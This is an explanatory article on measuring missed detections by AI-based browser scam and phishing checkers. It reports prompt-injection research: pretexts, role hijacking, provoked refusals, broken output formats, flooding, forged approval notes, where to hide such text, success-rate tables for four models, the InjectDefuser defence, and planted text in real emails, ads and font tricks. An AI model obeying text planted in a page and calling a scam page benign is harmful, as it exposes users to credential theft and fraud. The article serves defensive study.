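# False negatives from manipulated AI verdicts in browser security, and how to measure their rate

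## How a browser's AI reaches a verdict, and what counts as a false negative

In phishing, an attacker puts up a page that imitates the login screen of a bank, mail service or employer, and collects the passwords or card numbers that visitors type into it. In a tech-support scam, the page claims that the visitor's computer has a virus or some other serious fault, and the scammer then charges for a useless repair or persuades the victim to grant remote access to the machine. Writing for the security team of Google's Chrome browser, Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025) note in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* that these pages often imitate system alerts, fill the whole screen and disable the keyboard and mouse.

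Browsers have long protected their users with blocklists of addresses already found to be malicious. The browser checks each address against the list and shows a warning if it finds a match. Safe Browsing, the Google service behind Chrome's warnings, has run since 2005, according to Infobae's *Google lanza en Chrome alerta que distingue sitios “sospechosos”* (2026). A blocklist cannot cover a page that nobody has found yet, and Bawa and colleagues report that the average malicious site lasts less than ten minutes, so a page can be gone before any automated crawler reaches it. This is the main reason for bringing in large language models (LLMs), which can read and assess a page that is on no list.

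The attacker writes the page, and therefore most of what the model reads. This means the attacker can influence the verdict, which is the decision (malicious, benign or no usable answer) that a detector returns on a page. One method is prompt injection, which is placing text in the page to instruct or sway the model. A malicious page that gets through, for whatever reason, is a false negative, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of malicious pages that get through. This rate is hard to measure in practice because a page that gets through triggers no alert.

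### One page through Chrome's Enhanced Protection

Chrome's Safe Browsing has two modes, Standard Protection and Enhanced Protection. Users have to opt in to Enhanced Protection, and by Google's count more than a billion had done so by 2025. Suppose one of them opens a page with a fake virus alert that a scammer put online five minutes ago.

In the design Google introduced in spring 2025, the check began when a page called the keyboard lock API, a browser function that lets a full-screen page capture keys such as Escape. Scammers use this function to make a page hard to leave, though games and remote-desktop tools also have legitimate uses for it. Chrome then passed the page's contents to Gemini Nano, a small version of Google's Gemini model that runs on the user's computer, and used it to extract security signals such as the page's intent. Chrome sent these signals to the Safe Browsing servers,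 which combined them with other information about the site and returned the final verdict. If the verdict was "likely scam", Chrome covered the page with a warning.

So the language model supplied evidence, and a different system made the decision. An attacker who gets the model to describe a scam page as an ordinary help page has corrupted one input to the verdict, and the domain's poor reputation may still be enough for a warning. But a domain that is five minutes old may have no reputation at all, so the model's reading of the page presumably counts for more. Bawa and colleagues do not say how much weight each input gets, so outsiders cannot calculate how often a wrong signal from the model becomes a wrong verdict from the browser.

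Google introduced the pipeline in stages. According to the *Chrome 137 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2025), version 134 collected a brand name and a summary of intent from pages that triggered keyboard lock, and version 135 began showing warnings based on them. Version 137 added a second trigger, a reputation score from Google's servers, and the warnings again followed one version later. A silent stage lets a developer compare verdicts with known outcomes before any user sees a warning, though Google does not give that as its reason. The Android version started from different evidence. The *Chrome 145 Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) describe a check on the phone that looks for scams in a page's visual features and then gets the final verdict from Safe Browsing.

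In October 2026 Google changed the central part of this design. *Chrome flags malicious commands that scammers pass off as fixes* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the scam check for Enhanced Protection users now runs on a Gemini model on Google's servers, and that it covers fake antivirus and fake browser-update pages as well as tech-support scams. Chrome also uses more signals now. *Chrome Adds New Defences To Fight Online Scams* (ETV Bharat, 2026) lists the brand, the page's intent and a scam likelihood score, which Safe Browsing weighs with domain reputation and other signals.

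The move to a server model closed some gaps in coverage. The on-device check had worked only on computers able to run the model, as the Italian news site Punto Informatico points out in *Google Chrome*. Even those computers could lack the model. In a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google said that Gemini Nano uninstalled itself when a device ran low on resources, and that it had begun rolling out a setting to remove the model in February 2026.

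Bawa and colleagues had argued for the on-device model partly because a site can show one page to a security crawler and another to a real visitor, and a model in the visitor's browser reads the page the visitor sees. Google should keep most of that advantage, because the text sent to the server still comes from the visitor's browser.

Chrome still sends page text to the model only when a site already shows what Google calls high-confidence scam indicators. Help Net Security does not list these indicators, and it is unclear whether use of the keyboard lock is still among them. This condition protects privacy and saves computation, but the model does not analyze scam pages that lack the indicators, so their authors do not need to fool it.

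Google added a separate check for ClickFix scams, in which a page invents a fault and tells the visitor to "fix" it by copying a command and running it outside the browser. The command copied to the clipboard can differ from the one shown on the screen. When an Enhanced Protection user copies a suspicious command, Chrome strips out personal information and sends the rest to Safe Browsing. Because this check evaluates the command, a page that passed the first check can still trigger a warning later. Anyone counting false negatives has to decide beforehand whether to count such a page as one.

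### Verdicts in extensions, assistants and agents

Chrome's pipeline runs without a request from the user and uses Google's data about domains. Other tools base their verdicts on less evidence, and a mistaken "benign" has different consequences in each tool.

A browser extension is an add-on, often from a third party. An extension that classifies pages may read only the address (URL), or also the HTML, which is the page's source code, or a screenshot. This choice determines where manipulation can enter. Text in the body of the page can't manipulate a classifier that reads only URLs, but the classifier can't detect anything there either. A classifier that reads HTML also receives text that the browser never displays, while one that reads screenshots works from roughly what the user sees. After a benign verdict, the extension typically does nothing, so the page stays open and no warning appears.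 The same thing happens when the extension's request to its model times out and the developer has chosen to allow the page in that case, a choice engineers call fail-open. The user therefore can't tell a benign verdict from a check that timed out.

An AI assistant responds when the user asks it something. Gemini in Chrome can answer questions about the current page and, since version 143, about up to ten open tabs, according to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* for version 147. Users can also ask about the whole page from the address bar, as Google describes in *Go behind the browser with Chrome's new AI features*. Google presents both features as aids to reading and understanding. But a user can also ask whether the page is safe, and the answer then works as a verdict even if no one designed it as one. This type of assistant mainly reads the page's text, perhaps with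 the URL or an image. If the page is malicious, an answer that it is safe probably does more harm than an extension's silence, because the user who asked already had a doubt and the answer removes it.

An agentic browser acts for the user by opening pages, clicking and filling in forms. Google made its version, auto browse, available to some non-enterprise users in Chrome 144. At every step, these agents read the page's text and structure, often with screenshots. Their verdict is frequently implicit. The agent stops, asks the user to confirm, or continues, and continuing amounts to a verdict of "benign". It may then type the user's address or password into a form without anyone checking the page first. Google's release notes for auto browse give only its availability and the name of an enterprise policy setting, not how it judges whether a page is safe, so a tester would first have to define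 what counts as flagging a page. A refusal clearly counts, but a confirmation request that the user approves is harder to classify.

### The outcome table and the basic rates

For any tool, each page falls into one of four cells. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 pages, 100 of them malicious.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious page | True positive (TP): 60 | False negative (FN): 40 |
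| Benign page | False positive (FP): 9 | True negative (TN): 891 |

The right-hand column holds every page that reached the user without a warning, including pages on which the detector returned nothing. Four rates follow from the table:

- FNR = FN / (TP + FN) = 40 / 100 = 40%
- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 60 / 100 = 60%, which is one minus the FNR (other names for it are recall and true positive rate)
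- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN) = 9 / 900 = 1%
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all pages = 951 / 1,000 = 95.1%

This detector classifies 95% of pages correctly but misses 40% of the attacks. Its accuracy is high despite these misses because benign pages make up nine tenths of the sample and dominate the figure. This effect grows as the share of malicious pages (the prevalence) falls.

Many detectors produce a score and flag a page when the score reaches some threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malicious pages through. Suppose the table comes from a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that at 0.9 the same detector flags only 45 of the malicious pages and 1 of the benign ones. The FNR rises from 40% to 55% and the FPR falls from 1% to about 0.1%, while accuracy barely changes, from 95.1% to 94.4%. Neither threshold is inherently correct. Users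 who see frequent false warnings learn to click past them, which pushes developers towards high thresholds, even though these miss more malicious pages.

Since October 2026, Chrome has shown Enhanced Protection users a red, full-page warning for "dangerous" sites, where Google has high confidence, and a milder pop-up for "suspicious" ones. Infobae reports that Google describes the second type as a low-confidence verdict, and that the user can mark the page as safe and continue. Jasika Bawa of the Chrome team explained that tailoring the warnings lets Google show more of them safely. In the example, Chrome can act on the 0.5 threshold without showing a red screen for every false alarm. But the FNR then depends on which warnings count as flags: it is 40% if any warning counts and 55% if only the red one does. And if a user marks a real scam as safe and is harmed, the statistics still record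 the page as a true positive.

Some published figures are easily mistaken for detection rates. Google states that Enhanced Protection makes users ten times safer from phishing and other scams than Standard Protection. Help Net Security reports that this number comes from comparing the average number of warnings users see in each mode. Warning counts cover only the left-hand column of the table, true and false positives together, so an FNR can't be calculated from them without data from the right-hand column.

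### Three causes of a miss

The 40 false negatives in the example may have different causes. Suppose 20 of the 100 malicious pages never reached the model. Of the 80 that did, the model would have missed 8 even without manipulation. It would have flagged the other 72, but manipulation changed 12 of those verdicts to "benign".

Many pages opened in Chrome were never judged by a model. Until October 2026 the computer might not have had the model, and Bawa and colleagues describe throttling and quotas that limited how often it ran. Standard Protection users got no such verdict and benefited only later, when Google added newly discovered sites to its blocklists. Chrome still checks for scam indicators before running the model, so some pages never reach it. An attacker may well cause such a miss, for instance by building a scam page that doesn't use the keyboard lock. This evasion can be deliberate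 and skilful, but it doesn't involve the model.

Other misses come from the limits of the detector, without the attacker adding anything to influence the model. The phishing page may imitate a brand that the model does not recognise, contain too little text to make its intent clear, or score just below the threshold, such as 0.48 against 0.5.

Only the 12 pages in the last group were missed because of an attack on the model. To check whether a page belongs in this group, researchers can remove the manipulation and run the detector again. If the detector now flags the page, the manipulation caused the miss. If it still misses the page, the manipulation was unnecessary. Studies therefore need a clean run, which tests malicious pages without the added manipulation, alongside the run under attack.

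The parts combine in a short formula. Let g be the share of malicious pages that reach the model, m the share of those that it misses in a clean run, and d the amount by which manipulation raises that share. Then, as long as the manipulation does not change which pages reach the model,

FNR = (1 − g) + g × (m + d)

In the example, g is 0.8, m is 8/80 or 0.10, and d is 12/80 or 0.15, so the FNR is 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. The miss rate reported for this system depends on what is tested. A developer who tests the model alone on malicious pages that don't try to manipulate it finds 10%, and a researcher who tests the model alone under attack finds 25%, while the rate for users of the browser is 40%. Even a model that nobody could manipulate would only lower the FNR to 28%, because the other 28 pages get through without manipulation.

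A person who types a password into the page loses it in all 40 cases, whatever the reason for the miss, so the FNR has to count all of them. The reason matters to whoever has to fix the system. Unjudged pages call for wider triggers or better coverage, and ordinary misses call for a better model or a lower threshold. Neither remedy does much about text that an attacker wrote to sway the model. Bawa and colleagues listed prompt injection as a potential exploit when they announced the feature in 2025, along with "timing bypass", which presumably means that a page shows its harmful content only after the check has run. A page that used timing bypass would belong with the unjudged ones, since the model never read the harmful content.

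Two things complicate this division. First, a model sometimes returns no usable answer, and a fail-open design then lets the page through. If a quota ran out, the page belongs with those that were never judged, but if text in the page caused the failure, the miss is a result of manipulation, even though the model never answered "benign". Second, manipulation can backfire, because planted instructions are suspicious and may lead a model to flag a page it would otherwise have missed. If that happened to 2 of the 8 ordinary misses in the example, the FNR under attack would be 38%, 10 points above the clean rate of 28%, even though the attack changed 12 verdicts in the attacker's favour. Subtracting one rate from the other gives only the net effect of the manipulation, so counting the changed verdicts requires comparing the two runs page by page.

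## Text planted in a page to obtain a benign verdict

A language model that checks pages for phishing receives its developer's instructions and the attacker's page in the same input. The instructions, including the answer format, usually come first, followed by the page's address, source code and perhaps a screenshot. Models are trained to give the developer's instructions priority, but nothing in the input enforces it. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which reports on a public contest to plant instructions in emails to an AI assistant, describes the difficulty of telling instructions from data as an inherent limitation of language models.

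Planted text can work as an instruction or as evidence. If the text orders the model to reply in Esperanto and the model complies, it has treated the attacker's text as an instruction. But a model that calls a page harmless because the text falsely claims the page belongs to a security course is still following its developer's instruction to weigh the page's contents. False evidence is probably harder to defend against, because a developer can tell the model to ignore every instruction in a page, but not every description of a site's purpose. Honest pages carry such descriptions too, and the model needs them.

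*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes an experiment on security logs, which attackers can also partly write. Researchers planted text in malicious log entries and had the model GPT-4o mini classify them. Telling the model to ignore previous instructions never produced a benign label, but notes that posed as messages from a security administrator or team lead got 68% of the malicious entries past a classifier with no defences. According to the paper, the model detected the signs of an attack but gave them less weight once an apparent authority had vouched for the entry.

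### Five routes to a miss, and forged verdicts

In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) studied this problem in phishing pages. They assume an attacker who controls the whole site, including its address, but must keep the phishing form working and the page looking normal to visitors. They distinguish five things that planted text can do within those limits.

Pretexting messages give the page an innocent purpose by presenting it as a university research site, a training site, a security company's demonstration, a simulated attack by a company's own testers, or a web designer's test. In one recorded answer, GPT-5 classified a copied login page as harmless because text on the page described it as an academic experiment that collected no personal data.

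In role hijacking, the planted text tells the model to act as an elderly person who knows little about computers, an optimist, somebody in a hurry, or a prize winner too elated to be careful. Other versions describe a weak classifier, or a debugging session in which wrong answers are expected. The debugging story also worked on GPT-5, which responded with an explanation that the page should count as safe for this test case.

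An attacker can also try to prevent a verdict. One way is to provoke a refusal by planting a request for something forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. Either the model declines to continue, or the cloud provider's content filter blocks the request before the model has assessed the page. Another way is to corrupt the output format. The software behind a detector typically requires a field containing true or false, so an attacker can plant instructions to rename the fields or to answer in a different data format or another language. Koide and colleagues asked for answers in the voice of a police dog. GPT-5 put a bark in the verdict field, although its explanation correctly listed the odd domain and the copied branding as signs of phishing. The last of the five routes is flooding, in which the attacker requests an enormous or laborious answer, such as a full copy of the page's source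 code, so that the model reaches its token limit (a cap on the amount of text) or takes too long.

Attackers can strengthen these routes by hiding the text from visitors and by imitating the markers that show where a document ends. A browser parses such markers strictly and ignores the imitation, but a model parses them less strictly and may process the next lines as if the page had ended and they came from its developer.

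Planted text can also forge a verdict by claiming that somebody has already checked the content and approved it. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), a comparison of language models and safety classifiers that judge text rather than web pages, includes several variants, from a fake note of approval by a trust and safety team to a machine-readable field recording a passed scan. A forged verdict resembles pretexting, but the model has less to check it against. A working password form casts doubt on the claim that a page is a training exercise, but a claim about an earlier scan concerns events outside the page. Real systems also pass the results of one check on to the next, so such a field may look normal in the model's input. None of the 25 messages that Koide and colleagues tested is a forged verdict, so their rates do not cover this method.

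### Where the text goes

Koide and colleagues group the places where text can be hidden into six surfaces. Their main experiment used eight locations across five of these surfaces, and they tested the sixth, the URL, separately.

| Surface | Locations in the main experiment | What a visitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| HTML metadata | Description tag; page title | At most the start of the title, in the browser tab |
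| Scripts and comments | Comment at the end of the page; script comment at the start | Nothing |
| Visible content | Camouflaged text at the top of the page | Text almost the same colour as the background |
| Invisible content | Hidden block at the end of the page | Nothing |
| Embedded resources | Transparent image at the top; tiny drawn text in the footer | Practically nothing |
| URL | Tested separately | The address bar, which many people do not check |

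All six rely on what Koide and colleagues call perceptual asymmetry, the difference between what the model reads in a page and what the user sees. The researchers infer that visitors don't notice the camouflaged text, but ran no study to test this.

*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists further ways of hiding text in web pages and PDF files, such as covering it with an image, positioning it far outside the page, or using a font that draws every letter as a blank. A detector that works only from screenshots never receives comments or metadata, and it can read camouflaged text only if its model can make out faint letters.

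### The test on 2,000 template pages

For the main experiment, Koide and colleagues built imitation login pages for ten heavily targeted brands, including Microsoft, Amazon and WhatsApp. They wrote 25 messages: five for pretexting, eight for role hijacking, four to provoke refusals, five to corrupt the format and three for flooding. They inserted each message into every brand's page at each of the eight locations, producing 2,000 files. The models received the source code, a screenshot and an address made of random letters.

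The three researchers ran each file through four models, using three prompts with each: OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025 version), xAI's Grok 4 Fast, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Google's small Gemma 3 27B. Standard mode is a short question about whether the site is phishing. Advanced mode, taken from an earlier detector by the same researchers, gives detailed directions for examining the domain, appearance and source code. The third mode is their defence, InjectDefuser, which marks the page as untrusted, looks up the brand's true domains and checks the form of the answer.

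In a clean run on the same templates, every combination of model and prompt flagged all ten brands in each of five trials. In terms of the earlier formula, every page reached the model and the ordinary miss rate m was zero, so the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked samples that get through, is due entirely to the planted text. The ASR here is calculated over all 2,000 files.

| Mode | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
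|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.9% | 65.1% | 84.7% | 64.7% |
| Advanced | 10.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 55.4% |
| InjectDefuser | 0.3% | 26.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

Perfect accuracy on unmodified pages therefore gave no protection once a sentence or two was added to them. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that language models detected phishing emails with over 90% accuracy but were still vulnerable to prompt injection.

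Better prompting helped GPT-5 a great deal and Llama 4 and Gemma 3 only somewhat. It did not help Grok 4 Fast, whose ASR rose by 11 points in Advanced mode. ASR therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), AI email agents failed on more than 97% of phishing messages when given valid prompts that the researchers had optimised to make them fail. If a browser vendor publishes the name of its model but not the prompt, outsiders have little basis for estimating how easily planted text would sway the model.

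Koide and colleagues regard their figures as conservative because the models had an easy case. The brands are famous, the models can identify their real domains, and an address of random letters is an obvious warning sign. The choice of brand made little difference. The most and least successful brands typically differed by 11 to 17 points, and the association between brand and outcome was only about 0.10 to 0.15 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

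The choice of message mattered much more. Pretexting was the strongest technique across the models. In Standard mode it succeeded in 58.3% of attempts against GPT-5 and 97.3% against Grok 4 Fast. Only five of the 25 messages used it, but they produced about 29% of the successes against GPT-5. Role hijacking was also effective. The overall ASR depends on the researchers' mix of strong and weak messages, which an attacker has no reason to copy. An attacker targeting GPT-5 in Standard mode would start with a pretext and could expect a success rate nearer 58% than 40%.

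Planted text generally succeeded more often in metadata, scripts, comments and hidden blocks than when the browser drew it on the screen. Models with weaker vision were often protected from drawn text because they couldn't read the faint or tiny letters, while more capable models read them and could follow the instructions. A developer who improves a detector's vision to catch copied logos may therefore also make it easier to attack through images.

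### When a refusal counts as a success

Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the verdict field does not contain a valid "true". They include benign verdicts, refusals, missing fields and text imitating a bark, because each of these breaks an automated pipeline.

This is the right count for a fail-open design, because the visitor gets no warning even if the model's explanation described the page as phishing. It is too strict if the software blocks the page, asks a second model or refers the case to an analyst whenever it can't read the answer, because a malformed reply then doesn't let the page through. It is also too strict for some AI assistants, because a user who asks about the page and gets the police dog's reply will find it odd but will still read that the domain does not belong to Microsoft. However, blocking on every unreadable answer also puts a warning on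 legitimate pages whenever the model's provider has an outage or a request times out.

The overall ASR does not separate benign verdicts from unusable ones, so how much this affects the table is uncertain. Twelve of the 25 messages aim to cause refusals, broken formats or flooding. A detector that never wrongly returned a benign verdict but gave unusable answers to all twelve would have an ASR of 48%, yet a browser that blocked whenever the answer was unusable would let none of those pages through. The pretexting results are safer to carry over to such a browser, because detectors that failed there usually returned a well-formed benign verdict and justified it with the attacker's story.

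### Addresses, single components and real phishing pages

In the URL test, the researchers put the text only in the address and left the page unchanged. They inserted five messages (research, security education, development, and two well-known override phrases) into four parts of the address for ten brands, making 200 samples. In a separate test on real pages, Koide and colleagues took 25 phishing sites, each imitating a different brand, that the scanning service urlscan.io had observed and labelled malicious on the same day. They inserted pretexting, role hijacking and flooding messages into the metadata, the scripts and comments, and the visible content, making 225 altered pages.

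| Test and mode | GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL only, Standard | 20.0% | 33.5% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| URL only, Advanced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| URL only, InjectDefuser | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Real pages, Standard | 52.0% | 70.2% | 77.8% | 67.1% |
| Real pages, Advanced | 20.9% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 45.3% |
| Real pages, InjectDefuser | 8.9% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% |

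Text planted in the URL is less effective than text in the page, as expected given the limited space and character set. It still got a fifth of the pages past GPT-5 under the short prompt, and it is the only planted text that can reach a detector that reads only URLs. Grok 4 Fast did worse against URL text with the InjectDefuser defence (8.0%) than with the plain Advanced prompt (2.0%).

On the real pages, InjectDefuser had the lowest ASR for all four models, but it left GPT-5 at 8.9%, or 20 pages of 225, compared with 5 files of 2,000 in the template test. The narrower set of techniques and locations can't explain the difference, because 800 of the template files used the same three techniques on the same three surfaces, and even if all five successes had been among them, the rate would have been about 0.6%. Real phishing pages are messier than templates and do not all have absurd addresses,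 which may have made the planted text more effective. Llama 4 and Gemma 3 had lower ASRs on the real pages than in the template test, perhaps because the real-page test left out the messages that provoke refusals and corrupt formats. The 225 pages are versions of only 25 originals, so the figures are less precise than the sample size suggests.

Koide and colleagues made sure that every model had correctly flagged all 25 original pages under every prompt. This isolates the effect of the planted text, but it also excludes pages that a detector would miss without that text. That is another reason a browser's false negative rate on real phishing would be higher than these figures.

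Some detectors use the model for only part of the task, so the researchers tested two components that recur in published systems. One decides whether a page asks for credentials, and the other names the brand. Both worked from screenshots of 40 pages with nearly invisible text. On the credentials question, the attack success rate was 25.0% for Llama 4, 20.0% for GPT-5, 7.5% for Grok 4 Fast and 2.5% for Gemma 3. Brand extraction failed in 12.5% of cases for GPT-5, 5.0% for Grok 4 Fast and 2.5% for the other two. With 40 pages, 2.5% is a single page, so the ranking of the models means little. The type of error is more informative. In some cases the model named a fictitious organisation from the planted text instead of the brand on the screen. A system that then compares the site's domain with the brand's true domain would check the wrong brand.

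This matters for Chrome, whose model supplies a brand and an intent to Safe Browsing, which then makes the decision. Splitting the task this way limits the effect of a corrupted answer, but the planted text can still reach the model.

### What InjectDefuser does and what it costs

InjectDefuser adds three layers of protection to a detector. The first is a hardened prompt that encloses the page's content between markers and tells the model to treat everything between them as untrusted data. The markers contain a random identifier that the attacker can't predict, which makes them hard to counterfeit. The prompt also splits the URL into its parts, so that the registered domain is separate from any reassuring words in front of it. Finally, it tells the model to ignore role changes, format requests and pretexts such as research, education or a demonstration.

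In the second layer, retrieval, the software takes likely brand names from the page's title and metadata, looks up the brands' legitimate domains in a database and adds them to the prompt. The model can then compare the page's address with this list instead of relying on memory. In the third layer, output validation, the software checks that the answer has the expected fields and data types, repairs small errors and treats serious deviations as possible signs of manipulation.

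Each layer addresses a different route of attack. Random markers work against text that imitates the end of the document. Validation would catch the bark, but it can't catch a correctly formatted benign verdict. Similarly, in the log experiment in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, forged authority still tipped decisions towards benign when the researchers restricted the model's output to a fixed choice of labels. Only retrieval brings in evidence from outside the page, but the attacker writes the title and metadata from which the software guesses the brand. A phishing page that showed the brand only in its logo might not trigger a lookup, and a lookup helps only if the database is current and covers the brand.

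The hardened prompt names the kinds of pretext that the test messages used, so the 0.3% for GPT-5 measures a defence against attacks its designers already knew. The prompt is public, and an attacker could look for an innocent pretext that it does not mention. Koide and colleagues tested only single, fixed messages and left attackers who adapt to the defence for later work.

InjectDefuser helped some models much more than others. GPT-5's ASR in the template test fell almost to zero, while Llama 4's fell only from 84.7% to 61.7%, so it still failed to flag most attacked pages. Koide and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model follows the order of priority in its prompt when the page contradicts it. InjectDefuser can specify that order but can't ensure that a model follows it.

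The main drawback is false positives on honest sites. The researchers measured the false positive rate (FPR) by running all the combinations on legitimate but little-known websites.

| Model | Standard | Advanced | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 5.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.5% | 7.6% | 25.2% |

With GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, the defence did not raise the false positive rate (FPR) compared with the short prompt. With Gemma 3, the FPR rose from 6.5% to 25.2%, so about one in four unfamiliar but harmless sites would get a warning. Gemma 3's improvement under attack may therefore come from flagging more pages of every kind rather than from detecting planted text. Models small enough to run on a user's own computer, as Chrome's did until October 2026, are closer in size to Gemma 3 than to GPT-5.

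InjectDefuser's longer prompt adds only about $0.00072 per page over Standard mode, or some $720 for a million pages, and retrieval adds a few dozen more tokens. It also takes additional processing time, which Koide and colleagues consider an acceptable trade for the protection. That judgement suits a service that scans reported sites in the background, but a browser has less time before the visitor starts typing. If the browser fails open when the check takes too long, any added delay could let a malicious page through before the model returns a correct verdict.

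### Planted text in real campaigns

Koide and colleagues searched real phishing sites for planted text aimed at language-model detectors and found no clear case. Google ran a larger search for planted prompts in its crawl of the web. It matched typical phrases, such as requests to ignore instructions, then had Gemini classify the matches and people review the results. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the crawl covers two to three billion pages a month, and the search concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums. Google acknowledges that this method may miss uncommon phrasings. A pretext about security training contains none of the typical phrases, and a phishing page that lasts ten minutes may never enter the crawl.

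The closest known case on the web is a scam advertisement. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its source code contained 24 attempts at prompt injection, apparently aimed at an AI system that reviews advertisements. Several were forged verdicts. In one, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. In another, the attacker tried to close the data structure in which the reviewing system might store its result and add an approval. The attacker, who needed only one attempt to reach the model, numbered them in the code and varied the hiding place, including zero-size text, off-screen text, image files and encoded text that a script unpacked later.

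Unit 42's evidence shows an attempt to bypass AI ad review. Its article calls this the first real-world bypass, but also states that Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a deployed ad checker. Unit 42 also found a page impersonating a betting site, with visible footer text that recommended the page as the only trusted official source. Unit 42 classes this text as an attempt to influence search rankings and recommendations, but similar text could also affect a browser assistant when a user asks it whether the site is genuine.

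Most reported cases come from email. As with web pages, the attacker writes the text the detector reads, but email filters also have other evidence, such as the sender's history. In August 2025, a phishing campaign warned Gmail users that their passwords were about to expire. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* reports that the messages contained hidden prompts meant to confuse automated analysis. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, calls the injection only "possible". The blog *promptbait* (2025) explains that the text was meant to make the model produce long chains of reasoning instead of a verdict, which would make this a case of flooding outside the laboratory.

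On 6 September 2025, an attacker sent a fake Booking.com invoice with a hidden block of text. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes the attack, based on findings by the email security company StrongestLayer. The block contained irrelevant comments in several languages, an instruction to classify the email as benign, and a ready-made explanation for that verdict, namely that the email was an ordinary invoice notice from a business partner.

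Attackers have since more often hidden a large amount of harmless text in a message, so that the message as a whole looks like a newsletter or a piece of fiction. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described two examples in May 2026. One scam email about cloud storage contained the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter in letters of size zero, and another, about health insurance, contained a passage from a romance novel in almost the background colour. Neither text gave the model an order. Bertiger and Wescott say that injection with explicit orders makes up less than 1% of what they see, and suspect that attackers avoid it because developers now routinely defend against it. None of Koide and colleagues' 25 messages used harmless text in this way, so their results give no rate for the form that Sublime sees most.

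Attackers do use the more elaborate form. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026), Scholten and Filar, also at Sublime, analyzed a credential-phishing email that contained it. The planted text was disguised as technical data about the user's open browser tabs, then continued in the first person, as if the AI were describing its own policy of ignoring embedded commands. They think the attacker wanted the model to treat the attacker's words as its own. In a later post, Sublime Security said this type is not representative of what it usually sees.

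Hidden text alone does not show that somebody is attacking a language model. Microsoft (2026) observed a large phishing campaign that used invisible Unicode characters, a method familiar from prompt injection research, only to split words such as "funding" so that ordinary email filters would not recognise them. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* notes that hidden text also appears constantly in legitimate email, in footers, accessibility markup and template leftovers, so a filter that flags all of it produces false alarms. Murray's PhantomLint narrows the search by first looking for phrases that resemble known prompts and then comparing the source text with the text recognised in the rendered image. Its false alarm rate was about 0.092%, but it would probably miss a hidden newsletter at the first step, because the newsletter resembles no known prompt.

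None of these reports shows planted text changing the verdict of a deployed detector. Sublime's system flagged both of the emails that Bertiger and Wescott described, and the one from June. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen distinct cases of the newsletter trick in a single week. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. But the companies reporting these cases sell email protection, and they write about messages that their products or analysts noticed. If planted text had worked, the recipient would have received the email as harmless, and nobody at the company would have had a reason to open its source code.

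## Pages the model sees differently from the user, or never sees

A scammer doesn't need to manipulate the model if it never receives the scam content. If the model receives harmless text while the visitor sees a fake login form, it can assess that text correctly and still return the wrong verdict. Warning the model in its prompt about planted instructions and pretexts doesn't help, because the text it receives may contain neither.

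This can happen because a browser handles a page in three forms. The server sends the HTML source. The browser builds a document tree (the Document Object Model, or DOM) from the source, and scripts can then add to or rewrite the tree. The browser draws the tree on the screen, applying style rules, fonts and images, and the visitor sees only this rendered image.

The source and the tree differ when a script creates content after the page has loaded. In the "military glasses" advertisement that Unit 42 found, a script decoded the planted approvals after a delay, so that a scan on loading would miss them. It also drew some text on a canvas, which holds pixels rather than text. The same methods can hide a password form from a scan. The tree and the rendered image differ when style rules hide or cover text, or when a font changes the shapes of the letters.

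Legitimate pages differ in these ways too. Some news sites send the full article and cover it with a paywall, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that the AI browsers Atlas and Comet can read the covered text. Google designed Chrome's own agent to withhold embedded frames, such as banner advertisements, from the model when they come from sites unrelated to the user's task. This keeps text planted in an advertisement away from the model, but it also means the model can't recognise a scam in a withheld frame.

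Some assistants read a copy of the page that their provider fetched earlier, not the version in the open tab. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a measurement of AI search tools, found that the tools rewrite pages and reuse stored copies, and that users can't see how old or complete an answer's source material is. A page that turned malicious after the copy was made could therefore get a benign verdict even if the attacker did nothing to deceive the assistant.

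### The custom-font demonstration

In December 2025 the browser security company LayerX tested AI assistants on a page whose source text had almost nothing in common with what the browser displayed. The source contained fan fiction about the video game BioShock and a short block of apparent gibberish. LayerX had made a font that works as a substitution cipher, displaying the gibberish as readable English and ordinary letters as nonsense. Style rules shrank the fan fiction to one pixel and matched its colour to the background, while displaying the gibberish block in large green letters.

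The visitor saw a message inviting them to find an "easter egg" from the game by opening a terminal and typing a command that would have given an attacker remote control of the computer. The assistants read the fan fiction and treated the gibberish as noise. The page used no script and exploited no browser flaw.

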